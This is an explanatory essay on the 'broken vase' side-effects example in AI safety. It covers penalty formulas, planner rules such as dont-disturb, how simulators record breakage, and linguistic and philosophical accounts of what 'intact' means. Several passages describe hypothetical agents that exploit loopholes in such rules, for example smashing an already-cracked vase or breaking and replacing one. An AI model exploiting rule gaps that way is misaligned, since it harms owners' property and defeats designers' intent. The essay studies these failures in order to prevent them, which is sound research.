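# The broken-vase example in AI safety and what "intact" means

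## The vase example and the rule it stands for

AI safety researchers use the broken-vase example to explain side effects, which are changes that a robot or other artificial agent causes but that its task did not call for. In the example, a robot has a job to do, such as carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The robot's instructions cover the box but not the vase, so it goes straight ahead and breaks the vase. The natural remedy is to add a rule, "don't break the vase". But it is not obvious what that rule requires when a vase is cracked, chipped, glued back together or replaced with another of the same make.

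### From knocking over to breaking

The version that later papers cite comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways machine learning systems might cause accidents. A robot has to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and "a vase of water" is in the way. Amodei and colleagues write that if the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. They suggest that a designer who worries about this one vase in advance could add a negative reward for knocking it over, but they don't mention the vase breaking in that passage.

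Knocking over, spilling and breaking are three different events. A thick glass vase can topple onto a carpet and lose all its water without being damaged. An empty vase can topple and neither spill nor break. A vase can also crack upright in a robot's grip and still hold water for a while. Falls and spills can also cause different kinds of damage. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a simulation framework for household robots, computes mechanical damage from the forces on an object and fluid damage from the liquid touching it. Under that scheme, a fall could damage a vase while the spilled water damages a laptop beside it. Some spills hardly matter. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people may not care about at all unless the water was special in some way.

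Linguists draw a similar distinction between verbs like "hit", which report contact, and verbs like "break", which report a change in the thing itself. *Verb Typologies Revisited*, a text on classes of verbs, gives a simple test. One can say that the rocks hit the windshield but luckily it wasn't damaged, but the sentence contradicts itself if "hit" is replaced with "broke". *Verbs in the lexicon* (2014), a psycholinguistic article, hypothesizes that speakers store "break" verbs with a more complex meaning, in which an outside force changes an entity's state. "Knock over" fits neither class neatly, since it reports a change of position but not whether the object was damaged.

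In later papers, the harm to avoid is breaking the vase. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that should move a box "without breaking a vase in its path". *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a vase on the shortest path that would break if the agent walked into it.

The other events stayed in the literature, but papers came to treat them as breaking. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the side effect in its vase environment as "colliding with the vase" and reports, a page later, that the ordinary agent "breaks the vase". In another of its examples, the wind knocks a vase over and the resulting state is labelled "vase broken". *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024) goes furthest by counting the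 vase in its Simple Vase environment as "broken" whenever the agent occupies the same cell. An ordinary learning agent ran into the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes, and an agent that took part of its reward signal from a language model never did. In *Parenting* (2019), a box stuck in a corner stands in for the vase.

The merger does little harm in this research, because a vase with two conditions is enough to test whether a method removes the incentive to take the destructive shortcut. It becomes a problem when the same shorthand is used in robotics, where contact and breakage can each happen without the other. In the robot tests of *RedVLA* (2026), an arm on its way to a bowl or a can knocks over a wine bottle. This counts as "resource damage", although the descriptions mention a fall but no broken glass. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and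 colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite mismatch. A hypothetical robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher, and the pitcher goes off the edge of the table although the arm never touches it.

### Why the researchers wanted a general rule

Amodei and colleagues wanted more than a penalty for breaking one vase because they expected "many different kinds of 'vase'". The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. A designer who has to foresee and penalize each kind of damage will miss some. Damage without a penalty doesn't count in the robot's calculations, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a large disruption elsewhere.

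They had two further reasons. Side effects are similar across very different jobs (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture), so a good solution might transfer between tasks. People have also usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be bad than good. Leike and colleagues add that writing out every safety constraint by hand, as some planning research of the 1990s did, is laborious and brittle.

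A general rule against side effects only partly removes the need to define a broken vase, because someone still has to judge whether the rule worked. Leike and colleagues give each of their test environments a second score, called the performance function, which is hidden from the agent. In their side-effects environment, it subtracts 5 points if the agent leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. Krakovna and colleagues count side effects per episode in their 2020 vase environment. The ordinary agent caused one, and agents whose extra reward was computed exactly caused none. Someone has to decide what a side effect is before counting them. A programmer can do this for a grid in a line of code, but in a kitchen someone has to look at the vase.

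### One small room

The technical vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single example. A room is laid out as a grid with three rows of five cells. The robot starts at the left end of the middle row, its goal is the cell at the right end, and the vase stands in the cell halfway between.

The *state* is the description of the world that the robot's model holds at one moment. Here it has two entries: the cell the robot occupies, and whether the vase is broken. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring cell. A *reward* is a number that the robot receives after each action, and training steers it towards behaviour with the highest total. Leike and colleagues use a reward of −1 for every time step, to encourage speed, and +50 for reaching the goal. With those numbers the two sensible routes compare as follows:

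- Straight through the vase: four moves, 50 − 4 = 46.
- Around the vase: six moves, 50 − 6 = 44.

The sum has no term for the vase, so breaking it does not lower the score. The route through the vase saves two moves and therefore scores best.

A *penalty* is an amount subtracted from the reward. In their 2018 paper Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

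where r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and d measures how far the new state sₜ₊₁ deviates from a *baseline* s′ₜ₊₁, the state chosen for comparison. The factor β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline might be the starting state, or the state the world would have reached had the robot done nothing. In this room nothing else moves, so the vase is unbroken in both.

Now let d equal 1 when the vase's condition differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise. On the straight route, the vase is broken after the second, third and fourth moves, so the robot loses β three times and ends with 46 − 3β. On the route around the vase, the robot receives no penalty and still ends with 44. The longer route therefore scores higher when β is above two thirds.

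The calculation gives the right answer only because someone included an entry for the vase in the state. The choice of which features of the world to record is the *representation*. Without the vase's entry, d can't measure any change to the vase, so no value of β protects it. Amodei and colleagues recognised this difficulty in 2016, when they considered penalising the distance between the present state and an earlier one. They noted that a spinning fan is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation.

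Other researchers represent the vase differently. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) have a robot infer what people want from the condition in which it finds a room. They write about keeping vases "intact", but the feature in their state representation is the number of broken vases. If one of three vases breaks, that number rises from zero to one, whichever vase it was. Balaji and colleagues instead give every object a "health" value that starts at 100 and falls towards 0 as damage accumulates. A chip could then lower a vase's health by a few points, whereas a count of broken vases must either include the chipped vase or leave it out.

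A *state predicate* is a condition that is true or false of a state taken by itself. "The vase is broken" is a state predicate in the small room, because a programmer can tell whether it is true without knowing how the robot reached that state. "The vase is intact" seems to be one too. "The robot broke the vase" is not, because it describes an event, and the state of the room afterwards doesn't show whether the robot, the wind or the cat was responsible.

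### What the rule leaves open

To state the rule "don't break the vase" exactly, we have to choose a description of the world and a condition on that description. Each choice limits the other. For example, if the description records only where the vase stands, we can't use it to check a condition about hairline cracks.

Tsai and colleagues distinguish the intended safety requirement, which is what people want from the robot, from its implemented representation, which is the rules, costs or learned behaviour that encode it. An action that passes a safety check has satisfied one representation of the requirement, based on the evidence used at that time. In their lamp example, a robot that checks only the clearance between its arm and the pitcher can obey its rule while the lamp's cord drags the pitcher to the floor.

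A robot does not need a theory of intactness to walk around a vase. In the small room, the longer route leaves the vase untouched, so it satisfies every reasonable reading of the rule. The readings differ when the robot has to handle the vase, to wash it or pack it for a move, and must decide how much risk of a small knock is acceptable. They also differ after an accident, when the robot could sweep up the pieces, glue them, buy another vase or leave everything where it lies.

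Eight cases show the differences. In the first six, the robot has done something to the vase or its pieces. The last two involve only the maker and the owner.

1. **An unseen hairline crack.** The robot bumps the vase and a crack forms that neither its camera nor the owner can see. The material has changed, and yet the vase looks and works as it did before.

2. **A chipped rim.** A flake of glaze and clay is missing. Anyone can see the damage, but many people would hesitate to call the vase broken, and it still holds flowers.

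3. **All the shards on the floor.** The vase has gone to pieces and every piece is there. It is hard to say whether there is still a vase for the rule to protect, or whether the robot may now treat the pieces as rubbish.

4. **Shards lost or ground to powder.** The vase was already in pieces, so "the vase is broken" was true before and is true now. Something further has still gone, namely the chance of putting it back together.

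5. **A glued vase that holds water.** It does its old job, with visible seams. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put the point to Krakovna as an objection: vases can be fixed, so perhaps the agent could break one, mend it and put it back on the table.

6. **An identical replacement.** The robot smashes the vase and sets another from the same factory in the same spot. A description that records shape, material and position has the same entries as before, although the owner's vase is in the bin.

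7. **A vase made with a notch shaped like the chip.** The potter cut the rim on purpose, and its outline matches that of a chipped vase exactly. Nobody has damaged anything, so shape alone cannot be what the rule is about.

8. **A vase drilled by its owner to make a lamp.** There is a hole in the base and the vase will never hold water again. The same hole would be damage if the robot had drilled it unasked, but the owner wanted a lamp.

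## Intact as a yes-or-no property of the state

The simplest reading of the rule treats intactness as a single state predicate, written intact(v) for "vase v is intact", and forbids the robot from making it false. The model doesn't have to include the vase's past or what its owner wants from it.

A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It describes each state as a list of true-or-false facts called *fluents*, which actions can change. "The robot is in the kitchen" is a fluent, and so is intact(v).

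### Dont-disturb and restore

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposed two rules for planners that fit this reading, 22 years before Amodei and colleagues published the vase example. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, but the paper's examples are more ordinary. In one, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

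The stricter rule is *dont-disturb*. It takes a condition C and forbids every action that would make C false. If W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after the j-th of n actions, a plan satisfies the rule when:

dont-disturb(C): if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.

The condition may contain variables, so dont-disturb(intact(v)) protects every vase in the house, each one separately.

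The weaker rule, *restore*, looks only at the end of the plan:

restore(C): if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, or the goal itself requires C to be false.

A robot that dusts a shelf could use both restore and dont-disturb. It has to lift the vase, so "the vase is on the shelf" belongs under restore and may briefly be false. "The vase is intact" belongs under dont-disturb because it must stay true the whole time.

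The rules also differ in priority, since an order from the owner overrides restore but not dont-disturb. If the owner tells the robot to put the vase away in a cupboard, it obeys and leaves the shelf empty. If the owner tells it to smash the vase, it refuses, even though the owner has the right to smash it.

To enforce dont-disturb, the planner compares each effect of a proposed action with each protected condition before it adds the action to the plan. Suppose the action is to drive through the vase's cell. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses:

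- **Disavow.** If the harmful effect was already true at the start, the planner adds the action.
- **Confront.** If the effect follows only under some condition (say, the vase breaks only when the robot drives fast), the planner commits to preventing that condition.
- **Evade.** If the rule offers an alternative, the planner arranges it. In the file example each file must be either on backup tape or still on the disk, so the agent can copy a file to tape and then delete it.
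- **Refuse.** Otherwise the planner drops the action and looks for another way, such as going around.

### Counting changed fluents

Someone still has to write down each condition that dont-disturb should protect. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) avoids this list by counting *fluent side effects*. A fluent side effect occurs when a fluent's value at the end of the plan differs from its value at the start and the goal doesn't require the new value. A *fluent-preserving* plan reaches the goal with as few of these side effects as possible.

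Take a room with two rows of four cells. The robot starts at the left end of the lower row, its goal is the right end of the same row, and the vase stands between them. The model has nine fluents, eight for the cells the robot might occupy and one for intact(v). The two routes compare as follows:

- Through the vase, three moves: the robot has left its starting cell and intact(v) has become false. That makes two fluent side effects.
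- Around the vase, five moves: the robot has left its starting cell. That makes one.

Arriving at the goal doesn't count, because the goal requires it. Leaving the starting cell does count, which is a little odd, but it adds one to both routes. The cells in between make no difference because the definition compares only the first state with the last, so the planner takes the five-move route. A fifty-move route would do equally well, because the calculation doesn't penalize moves.

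Klassen and colleagues find such plans by changing the problem they give to an ordinary cost-minimising planner. Once the robot has reached its goal, the plan must check every fluent that the goal does not mention. Each check adds 1 to the plan's cost if the fluent has changed and nothing if it hasn't. In the small room there are eight checks, which add a total of 2 after the straight route and 1 after the detour.

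The count treats all changes alike. Suppose the detour leaves mud on two tiles that the robot can't clean. The detour then has three fluent side effects and the straight route has two, so the planner drives through the vase. Klassen and colleagues note that a designer could give a fluent for a broken vase more weight than others. If intact(v) has weight w, the penalty is 1 + w for the straight route and 3 for the muddy detour, so the vase survives if w is above 2.

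They tried the method on twelve planning problems, none of which involved a vase. The number of fluent side effects fell in ten and stayed the same in two. In one problem, where a robot truck leaks oil wherever it drives, the number fell from 17 to 13. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning on the altered versions took between 6 and 164 seconds. The slowest problem was a copy of one that took seven seconds, with irrelevant objects added, so this version of the method could be slow in a crowded kitchen.

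### A chip that no fluent records

Suppose the robot has to wash the vase instead. It is at the sink, and its goal is clean(v). Its model has three fluents: whether the robot is at the sink, whether the vase is clean, and whether the vase is intact. The programmer wrote the model so that intact(v) becomes false only when the vase shatters.

The robot knocks the rim against the tap and a flake comes off. At the end the robot is still at the sink, the vase is clean, and intact(v) is still true. The only fluent that has changed is the one specified in the goal, so the number of fluent side effects is zero. A careful wash also scores zero, so the planner has no basis for ranking it higher.

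Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their approach needs a description of the world rich enough "to tell whether a vase is broken". *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, a position paper by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise from the same year, defines a side effect as a change in the real world, whereas the earlier definition refers to a change to the state. The chip is a side effect only under the new definition. This definition is closer to what an owner would mean, but the planner can still apply only the old one.

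The position paper also points out that a person who writes goals for a model learned from data may misunderstand what the model's fluents refer to. In its example, the person doesn't know how small an object must be for the predicate "small" to apply. Similarly, an owner might see intact(v) in the model's vocabulary and assume that it accounts for chips, although the model learned it from pictures of whole vases and heaps of shards.

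A programmer could add a fluent chipped(v), and the planner would then count this chip. Someone would still have to decide how large a missing flake makes the fluent true. Philosophers' theories of vagueness address this kind of question.

### The vase that was already cracked

A less obvious gap in dont-disturb is that it protects only conditions that are true at the start, because it begins with "if C holds in W₀". Weld and Etzioni chose this deliberately. In their example, an agent must keep a set of files protected from readers, but one file is already readable at the start. The agent need not protect that file, but it must not expose any others.

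Their reason was that rules requiring a condition to be true throughout can contradict each other, and no general procedure can always tell whether a set of them does. Dont-disturb rules never conflict, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all.

The choice works well for files because a file that anyone can read can hardly become less private, but a cracked vase can still get much worse. Suppose intact(v) means "v has no damage of any kind", and the vase has a hairline crack before the robot begins. Then intact(v) is false in W₀, the rule's "if" clause fails, and every plan satisfies the rule for this vase, including one in which the robot hits it with a hammer. In the planner's terms, it can disavow the harm because "the vase is not intact" was already true. Counting changed fluents doesn't help either, because intact(v) is false at both the start and the end.

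Better sensors make this problem worse. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state. If a real robot's camera misses the crack, the robot records the vase as intact and the rule protects it, which would not happen if a better scanner had found the crack.

Accidents have a similar effect over time, because Weld and Etzioni compare against the state of the world when the command is given. If the robot chips the rim on Monday, it breaks the rule once. When it receives a new command on Tuesday, the vase is already not intact, so the rule no longer covers it.

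The programmer could choose a more lenient meaning, such as "v is in one piece". Then dont-disturb(intact(v)) protects the cracked vase against smashing but permits any number of chips and further cracks. The table shows what it permits under each meaning in the eight cases. In the last two, the robot is assumed to smash the notched or drilled vase later.

| What the robot does | "No damage of any kind" | "In one piece" |
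|---|---|---|
| 1. Causes an unseen crack in a sound vase | Forbidden, if the model records cracks | Permitted |
| 2. Chips the rim of a sound vase | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 3. Smashes a sound vase | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 4. Grinds up shards that were there at the start | Permitted | Permitted |
| 5. Smashes a sound vase and glues it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 6. Smashes a sound vase and replaces it | Forbidden | Forbidden |
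| 7. Smashes a vase made with a notch | Permitted, if the notch counts as damage | Forbidden |
| 8. Smashes a vase that its owner drilled | Permitted, if the hole counts as damage | Forbidden |

Gluing or replacing the vase makes no difference under dont-disturb, which applies after every action, including the one that broke the vase. Restore would apply only at the end, so whether gluing the vase satisfies it depends on whether a glued vase counts as intact.

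Dividing the vase's surface into small numbered patches closes part of the gap. Let whole(v, p) mean "patch p of vase v has no damage". Since variables cover every case, dont-disturb(whole(v, p)) protects each patch separately. An old crack removes the protection from the patches it crosses, so the rule still allows a new crack along the old one. But the robot may not chip an undamaged patch, even on a vase that was cracked at the start. This approach requires a model with perhaps a thousand facts for one vase, and a sensor good enough to fill them in.

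### How simulators and benchmarks record breakage

Most test environments are far less detailed. In the gridworlds where a vase appears, it usually occupies one cell and breaks when the agent enters that cell. The side-effects environment of Leike and colleagues has a box in place of the vase, so nothing in it can be damaged.

AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, comes closest to the predicate intact(v). Each breakable object has an entry called isBroken, which the developers define as false when the object is "whole and not broken". An object breaks automatically when it collides with a force above a threshold, which is lower for fragile objects. A weaker collision leaves isBroken false, so the entry can't record a hairline crack or a chip.

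The isBroken flag is also set to true for very different kinds of damage. A glass or ceramic vase shatters into pieces that the agent can't handle. A broken laptop only gets a cracked screen, and the agent can still pick it up and open it but can't switch it on.

In the AI2-THOR simulator, a program can break a vase directly with the BreakObject command, described in *Object State Changes*. No command reverses this, and the vase stays broken until someone resets the whole scene, so the yes-or-no flag for whether it is broken can't be used to test an agent on repair. The simulator records more detail for doors and drawers. It stores how far each one is open as a number between 0 and 1, along with a yes-or-no entry that is false only at 0.

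BEHAVIOR is a project that defines 1,000 household activities for simulated robots. BEHAVIOR's *Object States* lists 34 kinds of state in its simulator, OmniGibson, including whether an object is cooked, burnt, frozen, open or filled, but not whether it is broken. The project's annotators marked some kinds of object, such as wine bottles, as breakable, but this label does not record whether a particular bottle has broken.

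The rules for turning objects into other things also leave out breaking. The six types in BEHAVIOR's *Noun Hierarchy* are washing, drying, slicing, dicing, melting and following a recipe. If a robot in this simulator dropped a vase, the listed states would show a new position and contact with the floor, just as they would if it had set the vase down gently.

Balaji and colleagues built their damage system because they thought existing simulators had no general way to detect and measure damage. They added it to two simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. An object with several parts has the same health score as its most damaged part. This score could be turned into a strict yes-or-no property by calling a vase intact only when its health is 100.

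Recent benchmarks for household robots often state safety as a condition on the scene, but the condition doesn't have to be about damage. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests agents built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The agents completed fewer than 40% of its tasks safely. *EMBGuard* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes 161 scenarios with two kinds of safety condition. *Process* conditions must hold immediately before each action, and *termination* conditions must hold in the final state.

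These conditions resemble dont-disturb and restore, but as *EMBGuard* describes them, they have no exemption for facts that were false at the start. If a designer made "no damage of any kind" a process condition, a vase with an old crack would fail the check before the robot moved, so even a careful robot would fail. Weld and Etzioni's rule would instead let the robot smash that vase. A check before each action also misses the effects of the last action, so only a termination condition could catch a vase dropped at the very end. *EMBGuard* uses only the process conditions in its own tests.

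The *SENTINEL* benchmark (2025) gives a model a list of the objects in a scene, with their states, properties and relations, and a set of safety constraints that its plan must respect. A vase's intactness could be one of the listed states. *SafeRelBench* (2026) has 507 household samples, 248 of which concern spatial relations: what supports an object, what contains it and what is near it. An evaluator using conditions like these could fail a robot for leaving a vase half off a shelf, even if nothing has broken yet.

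The choice of simulator limits what a benchmark can check. The 2026 survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes SafeAgentBench, which runs 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, in the AI2-THOR simulator. A benchmark built on AI2-THOR can use isBroken to detect a shattered vase, but it can't detect a chipped one unless its designers add their own measurements. The survey also finds that safety benchmarks for robots and other embodied agents are still concentrated in household simulators rather than more open settings.

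### The case for a simple fact

Despite these gaps, a yes-or-no fact has advantages. Anyone who has the final state can look up intact(v) and get the same answer, which helps laboratories compare their agents. The cracked-vase problem doesn't arise if every test starts with a sound vase, as most of the gridworld tests do.

Checking intact(v) during planning also takes little computation. Weld and Etzioni show that the time to check an action against a rule grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the number of facts in the rule. A rule containing only intact(v) therefore needs one comparison per effect. They are more cautious about the time the whole search takes, since ruling out actions may shorten it or force the planner to look much further for a safe plan.

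They compared this with richer approaches. A designer could score every state of the world by how good it is, but the planner would then have to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan. Requiring the agent to prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would also be too slow. A less expressive rule about harm is worth having if a planner can follow it in practice.

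Leike and colleagues used Weld and Etzioni's paper as their example when they criticised hand-written safety constraints. The criticism applies fairly to the list of conditions, which someone has to write, but not to dont-disturb itself, which works the same way for files and vases. The list is short for a household with one valuable vase and a robot that never needs to touch it.

Weld and Etzioni didn't claim to have found the right way to represent harm, and they pointed to a case that their two rules can't handle. A robot has to break some eggs to make an omelette, and the question is how many. They suggested a further rule requiring the agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but warned that the planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

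## Where damage begins, from hairline cracks to chips

Weld and Etzioni's question about eggs and omelettes also arises for a single vase, because damage comes in degrees. A hairline crack is less damage than a chip, and a chip is less than a missing handle. A designer therefore has to know how much damage makes a vase "damaged", and how much an "intact" vase may have. Linguists who study adjectives have a fairly clear account of what the two words strictly mean, but no real vase is strictly intact.

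### "Slightly damaged" and "almost intact"

"Damaged" and "intact" are *gradable* adjectives: one vase can be more damaged than another. "Tall" is gradable too, but its standard shifts with the context. Someone 1.5 metres tall is tall for an eight-year-old but short for a basketball player. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), argue that many other gradable adjectives have a standard at one end of a scale. A door is open if there is any gap and closed only if there is none, so in their terms "open" has a minimum standard and "closed" has a maximum standard.

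Let D(v) be the degree of damage to vase v, with 0 for no damage at all. If "damaged" works like "open" and "intact" works like "closed", then:

- v is damaged when D(v) > 0;
- v is intact when D(v) = 0.

Several tests support this reading. Kennedy and McNally point out that a half-open door is open, while a partially full glass is not full. They also note that if the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor must be wet, and if the floor is drier than the countertop, the countertop can't be dry. Comparisons with "tall" don't allow such conclusions, since the taller of two people may still be short.

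In *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* (2004), Rotstein and Winter call an adjective *total* if it reports a complete lack of something, as "clean" reports a lack of dirt. An adjective such as "dirty" is *partial*, because some dirt is enough. They test adjectives with words such as "slightly" and "almost". In an example close to the vase, a jar can be slightly cracked, but nobody calls a jar slightly whole. The table applies all these tests to the two words in the rule.

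| Test | "Damaged" | "Intact" |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly" | "Slightly damaged" is natural | "Slightly intact" is odd |
| "Almost" | "Almost damaged" is odd, except for a near miss | "Almost intact" is natural |
| "Partly" | A partly damaged vase is damaged | A partly intact vase is not intact |
| "More than" | If A is more damaged than B, A is damaged | If A is more intact than B, B is not intact |
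| "Except for" | "Damaged except for its sound base" is odd | "Intact except for a chip" is natural |

Rotstein and Winter explain the first two rows by the space available on the scale. "Slightly" refers to a short stretch where a property begins. "Damaged" covers a range of degrees, so it has room for such a stretch, but "intact" covers only a single point. "Almost" refers to a short stretch just before a property begins. "Intact" has such a stretch before it, where the vase has only a little damage, but "damaged" has none if damage begins immediately above zero.

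Kennedy and McNally disagree with Rotstein and Winter about whether a vase can be neither damaged nor intact. Kennedy and McNally treat "my hands are not wet, but there is some water on them" as a contradiction, so on their account any vase that isn't damaged is intact. Rotstein and Winter allow the standard for a partial adjective to be higher on the scale when the context calls for it. They describe a glass with a few small spots that is certainly not clean but not really dirty either, and that the speaker would still drink from.

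Suppose a robot leaves a faint scuff on the glaze, and the owner regards the vase as neither intact nor damaged. The wording of the rule then matters, because "keep the vase intact" forbids the scuff while "don't damage the vase" permits it.

### How context loosens both words

People often call a thing intact even when they know it has small defects. Kennedy and McNally discuss the same looseness in other words that have a maximum standard. Someone may say a theatre is empty when a handful of people have come to see the film. Kennedy and McNally suggest that the sentence is strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purposes of the conversation. How close it has to be depends on the size of the theatre and how many people the speaker expected.

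Another possible explanation they mention compares degrees with the markings on a ruler. A line of 11¾ inches counts as 12 inches on a ruler marked only in half inches, but not on one marked in sixteenths. Similarly, a robot's camera may record D(v) = 0 for any vase whose cracks are too fine for it to resolve.

Rotstein and Winter allow the zero point to vary with context. A piece of cloth with no visible spots is free of dirt for someone dressing for an evening out, but a nurse who wants to use it as a bandage would require it to be sterile. Similarly, a flea-market seller might call a vase undamaged even though a museum conservator would list several defects.

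Under either explanation, a designer can't get a damage limit from the dictionary definition of "intact", but the designer's task differs slightly between them. If "intact" always means zero damage and people speak loosely, the designer has to choose how much damage the robot may cause. If what counts as zero damage depends on context, the designer has to find out what counts as zero in this particular house.

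### Flaws in a new vase

The word "intact" is unavoidably loose because brittle materials always contain flaws. In *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (1921), the British engineer A. A. Griffith tried to explain why glass is many times weaker than the forces between its molecules should make it. He proposed that ordinary glass contains tiny cracks and that stress concentrates at their tips.

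A crack spreads when doing so releases at least as much energy from the strained material as it takes to create the new surfaces. For a crack of length 2a through a thin plate under tension, this happens when the stress σ reaches

σ = √(2Eγ / πa)

where E is the stiffness of the material and γ is the energy needed to create one unit of new surface. With round figures for glass (70 gigapascals for E and 1 joule per square metre for γ), a plate that breaks at 70 megapascals has a crack about 0.018 millimetres long. That is well under the width of a human hair. Fired clay is brittle too, and it contains pores as well as cracks.

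The formula also shows why an invisible crack can matter. Since a is under the square root, a crack four times as long halves the stress the plate can bear. A bump that lengthens a flaw from 0.02 to 0.08 millimetres would leave a glass vase looking the same but make it much easier to break at that point.

If every flaw counts as damage, D(v) is above zero for every real vase, so "v is intact" is false for all of them. Under dont-disturb, a robot that can detect every flaw could then smash every vase in the house, because none was intact at the start.

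Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, considers the same objection to the word "straight". Philosophers might say that nothing is perfectly straight, so a word that meant "perfectly straight" would be useless. He accepts that people usually mean something nearer to "relatively close to straight", but finds it remarkable that they can still use the word to draw a sharp distinction. If two lines are almost equal in length and one is very slightly bent, a speaker can call the other "the straight line", but can't call the slightly longer one "the long line" because the difference in length is too small.

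"Intact" seems to have the same use. An owner with two similar vases, one with a tiny chip, can ask the robot to bring "the intact one", and the request is clear even though both vases have microscopic flaws. This helps a robot choose between vases, but it helps less when there is only one vase and the robot has to decide whether a small knock would count as damage.

A designer could measure only new damage by setting D(v) to 0 for the vase's condition before the robot first handles it, so that flaws from the kiln don't count. But even careful washing may leave microscopic scratches, so D(v) would soon rise above 0, and under the strict rule the robot would have damaged the vase. The designer therefore has to allow some damage and decide how much.

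### One grain of clay at a time

A word is *tolerant* if very small changes in a thing never affect whether the word applies to it. Van Rooij's *Vagueness and linguistics* describes tolerance as the notion philosophers of vagueness concentrate on. In its loose sense, "intact" appears to be tolerant, which leads to the ancient *sorites* paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The original version involves removing grains from a heap of sand.

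Suppose a vase weighs one kilogram and a grain of its clay weighs one milligram, so that the vase consists of a million grains. Someone removes them one at a time, starting at the rim. The argument has two premises:

1. A vase with no grains missing is intact.
2. For any number n below a million, if the vase is intact with n grains missing, it is still intact with n + 1 grains missing.

The first premise is that a new vase is intact. The second is that an intact vase stays intact when it loses a one-milligram grain of clay. This is hard to deny, because nobody could see the loss, and it seems absurd that it could turn an intact vase into a damaged one. But applying the second premise a million times implies that the vase is still intact when no clay is left.

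The same argument works for a crack that grows by a thousandth of a millimetre at a time, even though a crack removes no grains of clay.

If "intact" strictly means that nothing is missing, the second premise is false, because a vase stops being intact when it loses its first grain. Kennedy notes that people can reject the corresponding premise for "straight" or "bent" in this way, but not for "tall". However, if microscopic flaws count, no real vase is intact in the strict sense. A designer who wants the rule to cover real vases needs the loose meaning, and the argument applies to that meaning.

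### Three replies and the rules they suggest

Philosophers disagree about how to answer the argument. Their theories are about truth and meaning, not robot design, but each suggests a different way to write the rule.

**A hidden cut-off.** Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that the second premise is false because the vase stops being intact at one exact grain, although nobody can find out which. The theory keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false. Its critics find it hard to see what could set such a precise boundary, since nobody ever decided on one.

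A designer can't enter an unknown number into a program, but can enter a guess about where the number lies. Kennedy describes related work by the linguist Daniel Lassiter and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, in which a listener who hears a word like "tall" works out how probable each possible threshold is. Suppose the designer puts the cut-off for "damaged" somewhere between 0.02 and 0.10, with every value in that range equally likely, and sets a penalty of 20 points for damaging a vase. The expected penalty is the probability that the damage has reached the cut-off, multiplied by 20:

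- At D = 0.04, the probability is (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.08 = 0.25, so the expected penalty is 5.
- At D = 0.06, the probability is 0.5, so the expected penalty is 10.
- At D = 0.10 or more, the probability is 1, so the expected penalty is 20.

Uncertainty about a sharp cut-off therefore produces a penalty that rises gradually until 0.10. Beyond that point the vase is certainly damaged, so the robot receives no further penalty for making the damage worse.

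Supervaluationists hold that the way people use "intact" leaves many cut-offs admissible. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. The second premise is false because it fails at some grain on every admissible cut-off. But that grain varies with the cut-off, so nobody can truly say that removing a particular grain made the vase stop being intact.

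The matching rule would protect the vase under every admissible cut-off. For each c between 0.02 and 0.10, let intact_c(v) mean that D(v) is below c. The rule applies dont-disturb to each condition separately, so if the vase starts undamaged, D(v) must stay below 0.02, the strictest cut-off.

This approach also partly fixes the lack of protection for vases that are already cracked. A vase that starts at 0.05 fails the stricter conditions but meets all those with a cut-off above 0.05. Any further damage would make at least one of these false, so the rule forbids it. Only a vase that starts at 0.10 or above has no protection. Strangely, the robot may scratch a perfect vase by up to 0.02 but may not do any further damage to a vase that starts at 0.05.

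The designer still has to choose 0.02 and 0.10 as the ends of the range, and neither is more obvious than a single cut-off would be. Philosophers call this difficulty higher-order vagueness.

Comparing degrees of damage might avoid the need for a cut-off. Kennedy explains a proposal by the philosopher Hans Kamp that one person is taller than another if the first counts as "tall" under more of the possible precise definitions of the word. By the same reasoning, one vase can be definitely more damaged than another even when it is unclear whether either counts as damaged. The designer could then forbid the robot to leave a vase more damaged than it was at the start.

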